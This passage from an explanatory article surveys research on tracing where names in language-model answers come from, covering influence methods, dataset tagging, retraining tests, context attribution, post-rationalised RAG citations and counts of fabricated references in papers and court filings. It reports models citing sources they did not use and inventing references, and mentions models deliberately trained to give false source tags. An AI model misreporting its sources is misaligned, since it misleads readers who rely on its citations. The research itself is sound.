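For the facts that did depend on the removed text, at most 26% of the ten most influential sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned both things in the fact, such as Paris and France. The figure was at most 35% for a second model, trained on openly licensed texts. With one of the three methods, 66% of the Wikipedia model's top sentences mentioned only one of the two. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also scored highly, probably because the cosine gives a name more weight when there is little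 text around it.

These percentages may understate how well the methods work. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a sentence as a hit only if it mentioned both things, but they had also removed many sentences that mentioned just one, some of which may have been real causes. A fairer test would remove only the high-scoring sentences that mention one of the two, retrain the model and check whether it still gets the fact right. The models were also very small by current standards, and each condition used a single training run. Still, it is usually wrong to treat the top ten results as a list of training passages that contain the fact.

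An influence method ranks the training documents for any output, so some document always comes first, even when the name is made up. For an invented sleep researcher called Dr Elena Vasquez, the top results might be about real people called Elena, other sleep researchers and stories in which a scientist has that name. These documents could help explain why the model produced the name, as the search of OLMo 3's data for "Elias" was meant to do, but they wouldn't show that she exists.

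### Models that learn to report a source

Some researchers label text with its source during training so that the model can learn to report that source. In *source-aware training*, which Liu and colleagues credit to Khalifa and colleagues (2024), a model learns to cite documents from its pretraining data.

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, have the model name a dataset instead. They give each dataset its own tag and use every training example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other has a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The total loss is

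*L* = *L*(ordinary) + β *L*(tagged),

where β sets how much the tagged examples count. After training, a developer who puts the marker before a question gets an answer followed by a tag, while ordinary users see no tags.

Mo and colleagues tested this with five datasets, on subjects including medical advice, common misconceptions and invented authors. The version based on Llama 3 8B gave the right tag for 95.89% of new questions, averaged over the datasets. A separate classifier with 1 billion weights, trained to sort finished answers by dataset, got 97.95%.

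A classifier can do slightly better just by reading the text, which suggests that the tags may reflect an answer's subject or style rather than what caused it. Mo and colleagues argue against this, noting that the model's tags remained accurate and the outside methods failed when they changed the questions to require single-letter answers. But a single letter gives an outside method almost nothing to work with, and the model could still read the question.

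The accuracy figure also measures whether the tag matches the dataset that a test question came from, not whether that dataset caused the answer. Llama 3 had already learned from a huge amount of untagged text before Mo and colleagues began. If it answers a medical question using something it learned in pretraining, it can still only give a tag for one of the five later datasets.

A correct tag identifies a dataset, not a document. Mo and colleagues also tried finer tags, with a separate one for each of 199 invented authors. Their method remained more accurate than the others, but each tag still covers all the training examples about one author. Mo and colleagues don't know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. It also can't be added to a model after training, and someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

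Even a perfect tag would link the model's words only to their source in the training data. One of the invented authors is Jaime Vasquez, supposedly a prize-winning crime writer from Santiago. When the model traces a statement about his prize to that dataset, it has identified the source correctly, even though Vasquez doesn't exist. The tag helps only a reader who knows what the dataset contains.

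### Training again without chosen documents

The most direct evidence would come from the counterfactual test of retraining the model without the documents in question. Causal tracing can't replace this test because it only examines a finished model.

To allow for chance, a careful experiment would train several models with the documents, several without them, and several without an equal number of unrelated documents. Removing only the pages that state Elena Vasquez's birthplace would show whether the claim about her birthplace depended on those pages. Removing every page about her would show whether the appearance of her name also depended on pages about her.

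Removing text can also have side effects. Sindlinger and colleagues' filtered model got some facts right that the full model had got wrong. They suggest, for example, that fewer mentions of Warsaw made the model less likely to name it as the capital of other countries, so it could correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Similarly, removing a famous sleep researcher from the data might change whom a model credits with other people's studies, which an experimenter would miss by checking only for her name.

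The computation needed for retraining depends mostly on the size of the model. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU hours in total, including failed runs, for models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, training a model like OLMo 2 32B once would take tens of thousands of times as much computation as training their largest model. Chang and colleagues ruled out retraining even for their 8-billion-weight model. Repeating only the fine-tuning, as Park and colleagues did, takes far less computation, but it can't show what the model learned in pretraining.

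Outsiders can't use any of these methods on most commercial models, because the developers don't publish the training data. Influence methods also require the model's weights, and retraining requires the full training procedure and the computing power. A developer could offer something like OLMoTrace for its own model, but Liu and colleagues note that this could expose copyrighted text and personal information in the data.

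Outsiders can still search the web or public collections of training text. A page found this way may never have been in the model's training data, so it is weak evidence of where the name came from, though it can support the claim.

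## Names taken from retrieved documents, and fabricated citations

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program finds passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context, and the model writes an answer that usually cites them. A name in the answer may come from one of these passages, and the counterfactual test is easy to run by deleting the passage and asking again. But retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the name may still come from what the model learned in training, even when a citation follows it.

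### Removing passages and measuring the change

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this test into a general method for *context attribution*, which means finding the parts of the context that led a model to write a statement. It has three steps:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of the parts and record the probability *p* that the model now gives to its original statement. Repeat this with other selections. In one example, 32 repetitions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.
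3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the log-odds of the statement from the parts that were present:

   ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ.

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* was present and 0 if not, and the weight *w*ᵢ is that part's score. The fitting method sets most of the small weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

Suppose we ask a chatbot who led a 2019 study of naps, and it answers "Elena Vasquez". It had retrieved three passages: a press release that names her (A), a newspaper article that also names her (B), and an explanation of what naps are (C). The probabilities below are invented.

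| Passages in the context | Probability of "Elena Vasquez" | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| A and B | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| A and C | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| B and C | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| C only | 50% | 1 to 1 |

A and B each triple the odds, so each scores ln 3, or about 1.1, and C scores 0. Removing only A or only B has a modest effect because the other passage still contains her name. The last row shows that the model would have given her name half the time without either passage, so the scores alone would exaggerate how much the answer depends on the search.

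A passage can score highly without agreeing with the answer. If the press release said that Vasquez had criticised the study, and the model misread it, A could still score highly.

### Whether the model used the page it cites

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped cause the model to make that statement. A model that answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to support the answer has *post-rationalised* its citation.

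Post-rationalisation may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether Vasquez led the study, since a reliable press release supports the claim either way. It matters more for tracing where the name came from, and it also matters if the model attaches citations so carelessly that some of the pages contain the right words without supporting the claim.

Wallat and colleagues tested for this kind of error in Command R+, a model that Cohere built for answering with citations. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if they had picked it at random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

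*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), a later reproduction with a control condition, found much lower rates. The baseline model cited relevant passages for a planted phrase 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of the time on four sets of questions, and never in the control condition. Three models trained to search by reinforcement learning did no better overall. But neither experiment shows that the answers came from memory, because the model could have taken the phrase from the passage that originally contained it and then cited the wrong passage.

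Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested directly whether models were answering from memory. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory. They discarded about a fifth of the cases because the answer gave neither number.

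The share of decided answers that came from memory was 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models, 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters, and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

These rates depend on the details of the test. The figures above come from moving dates by 18 to 40 years. Moving them by two to five years reduced the largest Qwen model's rate to 8.5%, presumably because the false dates were more plausible. An early version of the test mistakenly kept the passages' original titles, which still gave the true year. This roughly doubled the measured rates.

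The test covers only numbers, but one could adapt it to names by replacing "Elena Vasquez" with "Ingrid Solberg" in every passage and title and seeing which name the model gives. One would also have to change anything else that identifies Vasquez, such as her email address or the titles of her other papers.

Detecting answers from memory without rerunning the model is much harder. Abbas and colleagues tried ContextCite on only one model, where it had an AUC of 0.51. They suggest that deleting passages, as ContextCite does, measures something different, because it weakens every answer that a passage supports without forcing the model to choose between two names. The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages, and had an average AUC of 0.79. But these methods mostly detect what the model already knew. One Qwen model could produce 220 of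 the disputed values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim also did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to a model picking citations that agree with the answers it gives from memory. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the edited passages no longer contained the model's answer. For the same Qwen model, the checker gave the answers from memory higher support scores on average, although none of their cited passages contained the number. It apparently failed to detect a changed date, and it might miss a changed name too.

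### How often references fail with and without search

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the links that ten systems cited worked. They counted a dead link as fabricated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3.0% of the links from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search were fabricated, as were 13.3% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. The rate for OpenAI's equivalent mode was only 3.5%, so deep research doesn't always produce many more fabricated links.

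The count will include some real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them. It leaves out working links to pages that don't support the claim and references with the wrong authors. All ten systems are from 2025 or earlier. Dead links are the easiest of these errors to fix. When Rao and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check and correct their own links, the share of dead links fell below 1%, though the checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the links.

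References that models write without search are usually worse. Almost half of the titles that GPT-4 suggested in the closed-book test were fabricated. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often in the DOI. These fabrication rates are for nonexistent works, whereas Rao and colleagues counted nonexistent web addresses, so comparing the results doesn't show how much search helps.

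A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from online forums to ten models with search and compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. Another language model classified 30.6% of the citations as seriously misrepresenting the page. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model, and GPT-5's was 42.3%. The classifications mostly matched those of human annotators on a sample. But the researchers couldn't retrieve the pages for over a third of the citations, and some pages may have changed after the models cited them.

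Specialist tools have similar problems. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Authors who don't check a chatbot's references can publish fabricated ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest count so far, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some titles fail to match for other reasons, such as formatting errors, so the researchers measured how often this happened before chatbots became common and counted only the increase above that rate.

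Papers from 2025 on three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles, contain an estimated 146,932 fabricated references. The data end in August, and the estimate assumes that the trend continued. The method gives a total but can't identify individual fakes. It misses real titles listed with the wrong authors. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference that authors copy from one another can pass as real.

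Naddaf and Quill's count relies more on checking by hand. The company Grounded AI used its software to rank about 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references were. *Nature*'s news team then examined the top 100 and found that 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. If the same share, 65 in 4,000, held for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. The true number is probably higher, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked, and the sample came only from five large publishers.

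Those 65 publications are about one in 62. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports much lower rates. A team led by Maxim Topaz found one affected paper in 2,828 for 2023, one in 458 for 2025, and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. The two samples cover different fields, and Topaz's total depends partly on how the AI his team used separated fabrications from formatting errors. Both counts suggest that the problem is real and recent, but neither gives a dependable rate for all of science.

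Fabricated citations have also increased in conference papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, analysed every paper from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one reference that matched no existing work, and half of these were at the most recent conference. Such a count can wrongly include papers whose references are real but missing from the databases.

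Figures for submissions are less certain. The company GPTZero screened over 700,000 references in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged reference. The organisers told *Nature* that they rejected manuscripts with confirmed fabrications but would not say how many.

Counts based on titles miss some of the cases most relevant to tracing names. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 candidates by hand and found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers on computing education. One had a real title and the right venue, but all the listed authors were prominent researchers in the field who had not written the paper.

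Fabricated references mix invented names with real ones. Zhao and colleagues found that authors in the unmatched references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match a real researcher's profile. Those who matched had 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real references. An example in *Nature* credits three real researchers, who have published together, with a review article that doesn't exist. The journal and volume are plausible, and the DOI starts like that journal's real DOIs but doesn't resolve.

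Zhao and colleagues followed preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material in legal filings. It listed about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal technology company Vaquill reports that by 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them in the United States.

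These counts don't equal the number of invented cases, because one filing can cite several and the database also includes filings that misrepresent real cases. Many entries mark the use of AI as "implied", meaning that nobody established it directly. The database leaves out fake citations that no one noticed and those that no court decision discussed, as Charlotin acknowledges in a statement quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for fake citations.

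### When the retrieved page is unreliable

Context attribution can correctly trace a name to a page that a language model wrote. If a chatbot credits a finding to Elena Vasquez because it retrieved one of the fabricated Zenodo records, its citation is correct and faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, but the name still doesn't refer to a real person. A company's website that quotes a nonexistent "Dr Vasquez" praising its product would cause the same problem. Search can easily return such pages, since blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of the citations in Seo and colleagues' data and company websites supplied 21.1%. Research publications supplied only 8.8%.

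A model that must answer only from the documents it is given can't use its own knowledge to correct a false page. *In RAG We Trust?*, a 2026 study, tested a model under this instruction with true but irrelevant passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer 83.7% of the questions from memory.

Models may also fail to check a source that looks professional. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity. One source disagreed with the others and supported its figure with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample. Models usually spotted the most obvious errors when they reviewed the claim alone. But in the conversation, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

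The experiment varied statistics and methods, but not whether a named expert existed. Its design would work well for testing this, by attributing the same estimate to a real researcher, an invented one and an unnamed source, and measuring how far each moves the model's answer.

### How to check one cited name

Suppose a chatbot states that Elena Vasquez showed in 2019 that naps improve recall in older adults, and gives a reference. A reader can check it in four steps:

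1. **Open the identifier.** For a paper this is usually the DOI, and for a court case the docket number. The title, authors and year should all match the reference. A broken DOI is a warning sign, but models also attach wrong DOIs to real papers. A working DOI shows only that someone registered a record.
2. **Ask the issuing body.** Look for the paper in the journal's own archive, under the stated volume and pages, and check that the journal itself exists. For a judgment, use the court's records. For an expert quoted on a website, try the university, employer or licensing board that she is supposed to belong to.
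3. **Find an independent record older than the model.** This could be an archived staff page or a library catalogue entry from before chatbots were in wide use. The date has to come from the archive or registry, because an uploader can backdate a document. Five websites that copied one press release count as a single record.
4. **Find the text that states the claim.** Read the paper, not just the abstract or the chatbot's summary, and look for the result about naps and recall in older adults. Check that Vasquez is among the authors, and compare her affiliation and co-authors with the earlier records in case they concern a namesake.

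A search can fail to find a genuine reference. Of the 100 suspicious publications that *Nature* checked, 22 had genuine references and 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. A missing article is much stronger evidence of fabrication when the journal's complete archive is online.

The third step can't confirm a researcher who began publishing last year. In that case, it is better to contact her institution, using an address that doesn't come from the page in question. An old record also doesn't rule out a human forgery. The Horn Papers, for example, are forgeries much older than any language model.
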